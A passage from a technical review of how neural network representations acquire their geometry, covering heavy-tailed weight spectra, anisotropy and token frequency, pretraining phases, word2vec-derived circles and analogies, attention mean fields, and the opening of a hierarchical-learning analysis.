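√((a − c)² + 4b²).

The eigenvalues are equal only if a equals c and b is zero, which is unlikely. If we require the matrix to be diagonal, b is always zero, so nearly equal eigenvalues become much more common. The eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are fixed, so in this case restricting the eigenvectors reduces the repulsion between the eigenvalues.

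The model generalizes this to N eigenvalues. The probability of a particular set of them is proportional to

∏ᵢ e^(−V(λᵢ)) · ∏_{i<j} |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

where V describes the pull of training on each eigenvalue separately and κ sets the strength of the repulsion. When κ is very large, the eigenvalues spread out in an orderly way and their distribution has the sharp edges of the Marchenko–Pastur law. When κ is small, they behave almost like independent draws, so some can be far larger than the rest. Hodgkinson and colleagues call the result the *high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur* distribution.

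The estimated value of κ depends on the structure of the matrix. For a matrix of similarities with one row for every combination of 1,000 images and 10 outputs, κ is 10,000 if the structure is unrestricted. It is about 100 if the eigenvectors combine a pattern over images with a separate pattern over outputs, and zero if the matrix is diagonal. The second case is a common approximation for the feature matrices of neural networks, so architecture could affect the tail in this way.

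For trained weights, the model predicts a spectrum that follows a power law with an exponential cutoff, even if the individual weights are not heavy-tailed. It also fits the reduced AlexNet well. Hodgkinson and colleagues report that the fitted κ fell as the batches got smaller. It was infinite in the phases with a clear bulk, fell to 5.5 and then 1.9 as the tail developed, and reached 0.001 at rank collapse.

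But they obtained these values by fitting the spectra, so a small κ is partly just another description of the heavy tail. It also doesn't explain why small batches would restrict the eigenvectors. Direct measurements of the eigenvectors provide some independent evidence. Martin and Mahoney found that the eigenvectors outside the bulk tended to concentrate on fewer coordinates as the batch size fell. That fits the proposed mechanism, though it doesn't show whether the eigenvectors caused the tail or changed along with it.

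### Why the tail is related to model quality

Much of the interest in these spectra is practical, because the shape of the tail can help predict how well a network performs even when we have no access to its training or test data. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) try to explain this with the *Bayes free energy*. This is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the network's features give to the training labels across possible final-layer weights, so lower is better.

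They show that, under certain assumptions, we can compare this quantity between networks trained on the same data by using only the final weights. For m outputs it becomes

F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ),

where λ is now the strength of a penalty on large weights. The first term grows with the average eigenvalue. The second rewards a matrix for having no very small eigenvalues. If we choose the λ that minimizes F, what remains is a constant plus

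½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

This expression is 0 for eigenvalues of 1 and 1, and about 0.38 for eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25. The best spectrum would therefore be flat, so the expression seems poorly suited to explaining why heavy tails are good.

Wilson and colleagues address this by assuming that trained spectra follow the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution, where κ is defined as before and β sets the exponential cutoff. They measure heaviness by κ/β and prove that this ratio has an optimal value for a given κ, so a tail can be too heavy or too light. In ResNet-50, κ/β fell during training, and test error was lowest when the ratio reached the predicted optimum.

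They also prove that, once κ/β is optimal, a larger κ lowers the free energy further. They describe a larger κ as a heavier tail, whereas Hodgkinson and colleagues describe it as a lighter one, because they hold different quantities fixed. If β stays the same, a larger κ makes the tail heavier. But at the optimal ratio, β rises in proportion to κ, the average eigenvalue stays the same, and the cutoff becomes sharper, so the tail gets lighter relative to the average. The second result therefore favours lighter tails, in agreement with the formula for the two means.

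The free energy tracks performance. Across image networks trained on ImageNet, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71. For two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5, the correlations were −0.66 and −0.77, but with only six models in each family, neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. During the training of individual networks, the correlation with test error was above 0.92. For the image networks, however, Wilson and colleagues had to set λ using the epoch with the lowest test error, so the method can't yet be used to decide when to stop training. It also failed for vision transformers and for networks that randomly switch off units before the final layer.

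The derivation assumes a regression task, a network that fits its training data perfectly, and final weights that are the smallest that can do so. Large language models usually don't fit their training data perfectly. Wilson and colleagues also apply the formula to earlier layers, where its justification is weaker. Because they assume the shape of the spectrum from the start, their account can explain why some tails go with better performance but not what produced the tails. They leave it to future work to show how particular training choices determine κ and β.

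## Word frequency and the uneven use of embedding space

Unlike the classes in CIFAR-10, which are equally common, the tokens a language model predicts roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few of them are thousands of times more common than most others. This imbalance is the oldest proposed explanation for why language models use their embedding space so unevenly.

### Vectors in a cone

A set of vectors is *isotropic* if it spreads evenly over all directions, and *anisotropic* if it doesn't. In language model research, anisotropy usually means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words point in similar directions. The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs, which is 0 for an isotropic set.

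The average cosine mostly reflects how far the mean of the vectors is from zero. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared vector of length c and a random part of length 1, with the shared vector and all the random parts perpendicular to each other. The dot product of two such vectors is c² and each has a squared length of 1 + c², so their cosine is c²/(1 + c²), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 3. Subtracting the mean removes the shared vector, and the average cosine drops to about zero.

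The covariance spectrum doesn't depend on the shared vector, because computing it starts with subtracting the mean. In this example, the spectrum is flat however large c is. Conversely, if half the vectors point one way along a line and half point the opposite way, the average cosine is 0, but only one eigenvalue is above zero. A finding about one measure therefore needn't hold for the other.

### How rare tokens drift

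A language model ends with a hidden vector h and an output vector wᵢ for every token i. The *softmax* function turns their dot products into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(h·wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·wⱼ).

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, derive the gradient of the usual next-word loss for each output vector. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

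- wᵢ(new) = wᵢ + η(1 − pᵢ)h for the token that came next, and
- wᵢ(new) = wᵢ − ηpᵢh for every other token.

If a token in a vocabulary of 50,000 occurs once in ten million tokens, training pulls its output vector towards h once in ten million steps and pushes it away in all the others. At the start, the token's predicted probability pᵢ is about 1/50,000, so each push is tiny. If pᵢ stayed there, the pushes would add up to 200 times the single pull, but they weaken as pᵢ falls.

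The pushes add up in one direction only if the hidden vectors have something in common. The gradient for h can create this common part. Each step moves h towards the output vector of the next token, and away from the average output vector weighted by the predicted probabilities. Early predictions are roughly uniform, so over a whole text the average movement is proportional to

(average output vector weighted by token frequency) − (unweighted average output vector).

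If all tokens were equally common, this difference would be zero. When frequencies are skewed, hidden vectors move towards the output vectors of common tokens, and the output vectors of rare tokens then drift together in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019. Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so the drift can also affect the input embeddings. In this explanation, the cone depends on both the token frequencies and the softmax loss.

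### Cones without rare words

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for cones in four model designs that build representations from characters or bytes, where rare words shouldn't matter. All four had clearly positive average cosines in at least one layer. But characters also have uneven frequencies (in English, "e" is far more common than "z"), so this result doesn't rule out frequency as a cause.

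Their results for sound and images are harder to explain by word frequency. In three families of speech transformers, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most image transformers also had anisotropic layers, whereas most convolutional networks didn't. Godey and colleagues therefore suspected *self-attention*, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. A softmax over the dot products of one token's query with all the keys gives the weight of each token in what that token takes in. Attention is sharp if a few tokens get most of the weight.

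They fed random embeddings to an untrained transformer block and added the same vector to all of them. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector, and longer added vectors made attention sharper. They then examined checkpoints of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. During training, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions in almost all parts of the attention mechanism, and attention became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention, which distorts the vectors.

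However, the alignment between the average query and the average key can't sharpen attention. If each key is k̄ + dⱼ, where k̄ is the average key, then a query q gives token j the score q·k̄ + q·dⱼ. The first term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. A large average query could still have an effect, because it makes q·dⱼ large for the same few tokens whatever the query. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their results show correlations, not causes.

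"Inherent" is also too strong. One of their image transformers, MiT, was isotropic, while ResNet-50, which has no self-attention, was not. Machina and Mercer replied in 2024 that some transformers aren't anisotropic. Self-attention may make a cone more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### When the unevenness forms

Most of this debate was about finished models, but *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) followed models through training. It first measured how far each token's input embedding moved from its average position after the initial warmup. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of next-token models, common tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model that fills in masked tokens, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller version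 and +0.1 for the larger one.

Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, perhaps because its training balances languages or masks half the tokens. In the larger version, the smallest and largest distances did lean slightly in the expected direction. But the average trend had the wrong sign, so EuroBERT looks more like an exception.

They also measured the direction of the gradients. For ten models, they applied PCA to activations from early checkpoints to find a few directions of high variance around selected tokens, then compared the squared gradient along these directions with that along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, it was often more than ten times larger along the high-variance directions. The ratio usually fell later, but not always. In the larger EuroBERT, it dropped from about 21 to about 2 at the inputs of the middle and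 last layers, but rose from 69 to 256 at the output of the first. They conclude that training creates anisotropy mainly in its early phase, and that smaller updates then preserve it.

High ratios are partly a result of how this test works. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of errors multiplied by inputs, so it tends to be larger along directions in which the inputs vary more, even if the errors are random. The test also can't show that frequency caused the concentration, because the models' token frequencies were never changed. The claim about timing is a more useful addition, and an earlier experiment is relevant to it.

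### Smoothing the targets

In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) changed the effect of frequency without changing the text. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on about 10 million tokens, much of it transcribed speech. Normally the training target gives probability 1 to the correct token and 0 to the rest. *Label smoothing* divides a share of that 1 equally among all the other tokens. Their method, *syntactic smoothing*, gives more of the share to tokens that occur as similar parts of speech to the correct one, so a rare verb gets some of it whenever a common verb is correct.

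With label smoothing, a token's output vector moves by −η(pᵢ − tᵢ)h, where tᵢ is the token's target probability. For 20% uniform smoothing and the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, tᵢ is about 0.000024 for every incorrect token. Once pᵢ falls below that value, the update moves the vector toward h instead of away from it, so a rare token can't keep drifting away.

They measured anisotropy as the average cosine over all eight layers. They also measured *frequency bias* with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. This bias is the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more common words, minus its accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the rarer words, in percentage points.

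| Smoothing | Frequency bias | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0.513 |
| Uniform, 20% | 5.5 | 0.402 |
| Uniform, 50% | 2.7 | 0.403 |
| Syntactic, 20% | 2.9 | 0.397 |
| Syntactic, 50% | −0.2 | 0.338 |
| Syntactic, 20% falling to 0 | 7.4 | 0.399 |
| Syntactic, 50% falling to 0 | 5.7 | 0.345 |
| Syntactic, 80% falling to 0 | 5.2 | 0.310 |

The text and the architecture were the same in every row, so the differences come from the training targets. Smoothing didn't harm the model's grammar either. Overall accuracy on the sentence pairs was 71.4% without smoothing and 71.9% to 73.2% with it.

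The last three rows fit the idea that anisotropy forms early. In these runs the smoothing faded out, so by the end the model was training on ordinary targets. Much of the frequency bias came back, but the average cosine stayed almost as low as with constant smoothing. Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between bias and anisotropy over the second half of training, but the table shows that one can change without the other. Raising uniform smoothing from 20% to 50% halved the bias but did not change the average cosine.

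Even the lowest average cosine was 60% of the original value. We can't attribute the remaining 60% to self-attention, because smoothing may leave some effects of frequency in place. The reduction isn't purely an effect of frequency either, since smoothing also discourages confident predictions in general. Training the same model on text with more even token frequencies would be a cleaner test.

### Three phases of pretraining

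Li and colleagues studied the other kind of unevenness, the covariance spectrum. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo-2, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and recorded the final layer's vector for the last token of 15,000 web texts. One of their measures was the power-law exponent of the spectrum. The other was the *effective rank*, called RankMe:

exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ),

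where pₖ is now the share of the variance along the k-th principal component. Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10. Shares of 90% and 10%, as in the earlier example of two correlated numbers, give about 1.4.

The loss fell almost steadily, but the spectrum changed direction twice:

1. During warmup, while the learning rate was rising, the variance collapsed onto a few directions. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B answered most prompts by repeating a phrase such as "very large" over and over.
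2. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold and the exponent fell. Meanwhile, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the statistics of short word sequences in the training text more closely.
3. Finally, the variance concentrated in the leading directions again and the exponent rose. Most of the Pythia models' improvement on trivia questions came in this phase.

Li and colleagues call the second phase "entropy-seeking" and the third "compression-seeking". The largest directions are not the most useful ones. When the researchers removed the ten largest from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on four-option science questions rose from 83.8% to 84.9%, but when they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

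### Skewed frequencies in a narrow representation

All these models have skewed token frequencies, far fewer dimensions than tokens, and a softmax loss, so comparing them can't show which of these features matter. Li and colleagues therefore built a much smaller model. A linear map turns each input into a low-dimensional representation, a linear classifier with a softmax assigns it to a class, and gradient descent trains both. When some classes were more common than others and there were too few dimensions to keep all the classes apart, this model went through all three phases. Li and colleagues then changed parts of this setup.

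| Class frequencies | Representation | Loss | Compression phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Narrow | Softmax | Yes |
| Equal | Narrow | Softmax | No |
| Skewed | Three dimensions for four classes | Softmax | No |
| Skewed | Narrow | Squared error | No |
| Equal | Narrow | Squared error | No |

Three dimensions are enough for four classes because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In every version without compression, the effective rank grew after warmup.

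In the version with all three phases, the common classes separate first, and the representation expands as the model becomes more confident about them. The rare classes start to separate later. By then they have no dimension of their own, so they reuse the existing directions, and the strongest direction takes up most of the new information.

Li and colleagues explain this with a theorem that each singular value of the representation grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Proportional growth alone doesn't guarantee compression. If singular values of 2 and 1 both double, they become 4 and 2, and the effective rank doesn't change. Compression also requires the larger value to grow by a greater factor. The growth factor can differ between directions under the theorem, but the theorem doesn't prove that the strongest direction has the largest growth factor.

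The table shows an interaction between data and learner. Changing only the class frequencies in the narrow softmax model can remove the compression, and so can changing only the width or the loss while keeping the skewed classes. Either the data or the learner can therefore account for all of the compression, depending on which one is varied, so dividing the credit between them makes no more sense than it did for Lewontin's wall. Compression is not inherited in the sense used here, because a different loss removes it while the data stay the same, but the loss alone is not enough to predict it.

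It is uncertain whether large models compress for the same reason. The small model is linear, has only a few classes, and assumes that its inputs are perpendicular to each other, so learning one example doesn't affect the others. Li and colleagues call their findings in language models primarily correlational. The spectrum did change again after pretraining in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of better and worse answers both raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. But each of these stages brought in new data, and the last two also changed the objective, so these results can't separate the two influences.

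## Circles, maps and analogies derived from word co-occurrence

Explaining why December ends up next to January requires information about which words appear together, which the co-occurrence matrix contains. Word frequencies can't explain this, though they may explain why the vectors of rare tokens move closer together. For simple word embeddings, researchers can now derive the circular arrangement of the months from the co-occurrence matrix.

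### What word2vec learns

word2vec trains on two kinds of word pairs. Real pairs come from nearby positions in a text, and random pairs come from drawing two words independently. If s is the dot product of the two words' vectors, a real pair costs log(1 + e^(−s)), which pushes s up, and a random pair costs log(1 + e^s), which pushes it down. For a pair that makes up a share a of the real pairs and a share b of the random ones, the total cost is

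a log(1 + e^(−s)) + b log(1 + e^s).

The slope of this loss is zero when e^s = a/b. Here a is the probability Pᵢⱼ that the words appear together, and b is PᵢPⱼ, the probability expected by chance. The best dot product is therefore s = log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), the pointwise mutual information. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved this in 2014.

Their proof doesn't determine which approximation of the matrix word2vec finds. Embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so the vectors can't give every pair of words its best dot product. An ordinary least-squares fit to the mutual information gives noticeably worse embeddings, because pairs that almost never occur together have enormous negative entries, and the fit uses most of its capacity on them.

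Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced each logarithm in the cost with its quadratic approximation around s = 0. Apart from constants, the cost of a pair then becomes

(a + b)/4 · (s − m)², where m = 2(a − b)/(a + b).

The normalized co-occurrence matrix uses 2(y − 1)/(y + 1) as a bounded substitute for the logarithm of y. With y = a/b, this expression exactly equals m, the target of the approximate loss, so the substitute is more than a convenient way to avoid infinite entries.

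If every pair has the same weight, training minimizes the squared difference between the table of dot products and the matrix M* of these targets. A standard theorem then gives the best vectors. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of M*, ordered by their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. With d dimensions, and as long as the top d eigenvalues are positive, the vector of word i is

wᵢ = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i)),

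up to a rotation. Anyone with the word counts can compute this without training anything.

Equal weights are an idealization, though word2vec gets a similar effect by skipping many occurrences of common words. For most other weightings, nobody has a formula for the solution. The main support for the simplification is an experiment on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, in which the simplified model learned features very similar to word2vec's, at similar points in training, and did about as well on standard tests.

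### Analogies from independent attributes

The formula doesn't explain why the vectors form recognizable shapes. For that, the matrix itself must have some structure. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, studied what happens if each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, two words that agree on an attribute appear together 1 + s times as often, and two that disagree appear together 1 − s times as often. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

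PMI(i, j) = constant + β₁a₁b₁ + β₂a₂b₂ + …

Each a is +1 or −1 for an attribute of word i, each b is the corresponding value for word j, and β = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)). Apart from a constant, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the attributes, so a word's coordinate for each attribute is ±√β. With s = 0.5 for both attributes, "man" is at (−0.74, −0.74), "woman" at (−0.74, 0.74), "king" at (0.74, −0.74) and "queen" at (0.74, 0.74), so king minus man plus woman is exactly queen.

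Without the logarithm, the matrix has extra eigenvectors for products of attributes, and analogies get worse once the embedding has enough dimensions to include them. On a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, embeddings built from Wikipedia counts also did better with the logarithm. *Analogies Explained* (2019) had already proved that embeddings based on pointwise mutual information give approximately linear analogies, and the attribute model also explains which dimensions those analogies need.

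The exact result assumes that every combination of attributes exists as a word, which isn't true of any real language. But analogies don't seem to depend on that assumption. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they still worked well after Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts.

### Why months form a circle

Months differ by degrees, so yes-or-no attributes don't suit them. In their work on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues instead assume that the ratio Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) depends only on the interval between two months. January and March would then co-occur at the same multiple of the chance rate as April and June. They call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged. This describes the months in Wikipedia well, except for how often a month appears near another mention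 of itself.

Under this assumption, every row of the months' part of M* contains the same numbers, shifted by one place. Let C(r) be the entry for two months that are r months apart, and multiply the matrix by a list of values cos(kt), where t is the month. The months r places after and r places before t contribute

C(r) cos(k(t + r)) + C(r) cos(k(t − r)) = 2C(r) cos(kr) cos(kt).

Each such pair gives a multiple of cos(kt), so their sum is also a multiple of cos(kt). The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector as long as it completes a whole number of cycles per year, and the same is true of the sine wave. Principal components of any smooth, ordered data are waves for the same mathematical reason, but here the smoothness comes from word counts.

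The size of each wave depends on how C falls with the interval Δ. In Wikipedia, an exponential e^(−Δ/σ) fits well, where σ sets how quickly the association fades. Karkada and colleagues measure time on a scale from −1 to 1, so a year has length 2. They also add the contributions from earlier and later years, since a mention of April near January could refer to the April before or after it.

As an illustration, take σ = 1, which is six months. The entry of M* is then 1.16 for neighbouring months, 0.96 for months a quarter of a year apart and 0.85 for opposite months. The amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is

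aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)),

which gives about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15 for the first three waves. (The formula assumes that the calendar has many evenly spaced dates. For exactly twelve, the amplitudes are 0.43, 0.23 and 0.17.) If θ is a month's angle around the calendar, its vector is proportional to

(0.43 cos θ, 0.43 sin θ, 0.22 cos 2θ, 0.22 sin 2θ, 0.15 cos 3θ, …).

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year, and the next two trace a circle about half as large twice a year. The smaller circle adds ripples to the full curve, which in three dimensions rises and falls twice on its way round, like the rim of a saddle-shaped crisp. With exactly twelve months, the main circle accounts for 61% of the variance and the smaller one for 17%, so a flat plot of the main circle leaves out 39%.

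When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases like "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. The theory predicted the loop's overall size less accurately. It assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. It still correctly predicted the waves' frequencies and relative sizes.

### Timelines, maps and linear probes

Years don't wrap around, so the ends of the timeline matter and the waves no longer need to complete whole cycles. With σ = 1, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the next slowest completes about 1.05. Plotting one against the other gives an open curve. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars. So many articles are about those years that co-occurrence depends on the date as well as the interval between years. The kinks are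 good evidence for the theory, because they appear where the symmetry it assumes is broken.

For maps, distance in two dimensions replaces the interval. US states are unevenly spaced, so the eigenvectors have no simple formula, but a computer can still find them. Karkada and colleagues assumed that association between states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, and chose the rate of decay by eye. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, for example from one coast to the other. The researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings, in EmbeddingGemma (a model that turns whole texts into vectors) and in Gemma 2 2B.

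The same waves explain why linear probes can predict dates and coordinates. A probe can only add up multiples of the components it receives, and on the scale from −1 to 1, any position x is a sum of sine waves:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The best probe leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained with only the slowest sine wave, 24% with two waves, and about 6% with ten. The leading principal components contain the slowest waves, which are also the most useful for this sum, so a probe can do well with few components. According to the theory, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components on a timeline but four times as many on a map.

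A network therefore doesn't need a special direction for the year or for latitude. If similarity falls smoothly with distance, a probe can construct such a direction from the waves. Reading coordinates from a model with a probe is thus weaker evidence that the model learned a map, although the coordinates are still available for the model to use.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The months' vectors form a circle in the right order even when information about how often months appear near each other is removed. Karkada and colleagues took the matrix for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products of the months' vectors closely matched the original entries.

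The information must therefore come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "January" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Across thousands of such words, the rows for December and January are similar, so the two months get similar vectors even if the entry for that pair is zero.

Karkada and colleagues model this by giving every seasonal word a time of year at which it is most common. Suppose a word's frequency varies over the year as 1 + 0.5 cos(t − tᵢ), where tᵢ is its peak. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

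Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + 0.125 cos(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

Words that peak at the same time of year appear together 12.5% more often than they would by chance, and words that peak half a year apart appear together 12.5% less often. The translation symmetry now follows from the seasons and applies to every seasonal word, not only to the months.

This also explains why the deletion has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. With enough seasonal words, it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. Limiting the embeddings to 1,000 dimensions also helps, because a model with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix would reproduce the deletion too.

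A much smaller matrix, with just the months and ten seasonal words, also gave the right order, but replacing the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen" did not. Karkada and colleagues picked the seasonal words using the original month vectors and the order of the calendar, so the test with seasonal words is slightly weaker than it seems. They made no such selection in the experiment with 25,000 words.

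They edited the matrix rather than the text, so the months' associations with all other words did not change. Deleting whole sentences would have changed some of those associations. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed the sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues give the same explanation for that result, that many other words share the attribute.

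The circle is therefore a derivation in the sense defined earlier, because it follows from the statistics of the vocabulary as a whole. It isn't a copy of a circular pattern in the months' own counts, since it persists without those counts.

### What learning still contributes

The derivation takes several things from the learner. One is the number of dimensions, which determines how many eigenvectors the embedding keeps. Training time matters too, because gradient descent from small random vectors learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first. In the 2025 analysis by Karkada and colleagues, the variance along the k-th eigenvector reaches half its final value after a time of about

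(1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/ε),

where ε is its variance at the start. If the twelve months were the whole vocabulary, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the twice-yearly wave would take about three times as long as the yearly one. Stopping in between would give an almost perfectly flat circle. The data determine the ripples, but the length of training determines whether they are there yet.

The order in which a model learns concepts isn't inevitable either. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified next-word model, in which concepts also correspond to principal components of the training statistics. The model learns these concepts at different times with an ordinary squared loss, but all at once with a suitably weighted one.

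The circle's roundness also depends on training. Standard word2vec gives each word two vectors, one as the central word of a pair and one as the neighbour. The loss depends only on dot products between the two kinds. Stretching all the central-word vectors tenfold in one direction and shrinking the neighbour vectors by the same factor in that direction would leave every dot product the same, but the months would form a long, thin ellipse. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by starting with two sets of small vectors that are rotated copies of each other. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps the two sets balanced, so the months end up on a circle. This is a case of selection, because both shapes are compatible with the data and the loss.

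These choices affect the shape's proportions more than the order of the months around it. December is still next to January on an ellipse or on a circle without ripples. A fairly wide range of learners inherit the calendar order from the data, but not the exact geometry.

A fixed table of word pairs can't take context into account. The ambiguity of "May" distorts the circle of months in word embeddings, and in Gemma 2 2B the distortion persisted through all the layers when the prompt was just the name of the month. It faded from layer to layer when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". Karkada and colleagues don't explain this process, and their theory has no equivalent of it.

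### From word embeddings to transformers

It is harder to show that co-occurrence explains the geometry of a full language model. Gemma's circle shows that its vectors for nearby months are similar, but not that co-occurrence made them so. Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion experiment only on word embeddings. Training a transformer on text in which months never appear together would be a more direct test.

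Gemma also has patterns that the word counts don't predict. It processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar vectors. The strongest component of its vectors for US states mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their maps.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested co-occurrence inside transformers more directly. To predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most common tokens at every layer, they first measured the average attention from one token to another in each part of the attention mechanism (each *head*) over a large collection of web text. They call this table of averages the *mean field*. They then computed the token vectors layer by layer from the input embeddings, using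 the mean field in place of real attention and keeping the model's other weights, without running the model on any text.

They then replaced the measured attention with a table of how often tokens appear within five words of each other. As a baseline, they ran each token through the model on its own. They scored the predictions by subtracting the overall mean, taking the cosine between the predicted and actual average vectors, and averaging over layers.

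| Attention used for the prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None, each token on its own | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence can reproduce much of the effect of average attention, but the result is less impressive when compared with the baseline. Co-occurrence improves on the baseline by 0.037 in GPT-2 and 0.038 in Gemma, about a third and a quarter of the improvement from measured attention (0.110 and 0.144). In a larger model, Qwen-3-14B, co-occurrence scored only 0.258, well below the baseline, but a numerical instability in the first layer makes that number hard to interpret.

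The high baseline isn't evidence against co-occurrence, though, because all three predictions use the trained input embeddings and weights, which may already contain a lot of what the model learned from word pairs. The experiment shows that co-occurrence can only partly replace attention, but it doesn't test where the embeddings' structure came from.

Co-occurrence seems to describe models much better early in training. Adler and colleagues studied checkpoints of Pythia with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they replaced each head's output with one computed from average attention and average token vectors, which depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement made almost no difference to the loss, even though the loss fell by more than three nats (the units of the natural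 logarithm) in that period. Attention was still close to its random starting state, and each head spread it fairly evenly. Each token therefore received roughly the average of the tokens before it, which is similar to the information in a table of word pairs.

The real and simplified models began to diverge after about step 128. The gap widened sharply until steps 1,000–2,000, when Pythia develops *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. The timing was the same for all three model sizes. By the end of training, the larger real models had lower losses, but the simplified versions of all three had similar losses. The advantage of size therefore came mostly from processing that depends on the particular context.

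Even a perfect prediction of each token's average vector would leave much of the variance in the later layers unexplained. With all dimensions weighted equally, the identity of a token accounts for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2's vectors at the input to the first layer, but only about 25% at the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the share falls from 85% to about 15%. Co-occurrence can therefore account for the typical position of "May" among the months much better than for the vector the model computes for it in a particular sentence.

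## Hierarchical data and tree-like geometry

Months can be arranged in a ring and places on a map, but birds and flowers belong to a tree of categories. Right angles between category vectors turned out to be weak evidence that a network represents such a tree. To find better evidence, we need to know how a tree in the data should affect the vectors. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives this for a network simple enough to solve exactly.

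### Four items and seven properties

The network is linear, with one hidden layer. It receives an item and learns to output that item's properties. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs contain no hint about which items are alike. All the structure is in the targets:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
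| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns, each pairing a contrast between items with a contrast between properties. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. We can find the patterns by counting shared properties. Each item shares 3 properties with itself, 2 with its neighbour on the tree and 1 with each of the others. Multiplying this table of counts by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the canary, so the contrast between animals and plants is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, and its singular value is √3. The pattern that all four items share has singular value √7, and the two fine contrasts (canary against salmon, oak against rose) each have singular value 1.

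If training starts from small random weights and takes small steps, each pattern grows almost independently of the others. Its strength a follows

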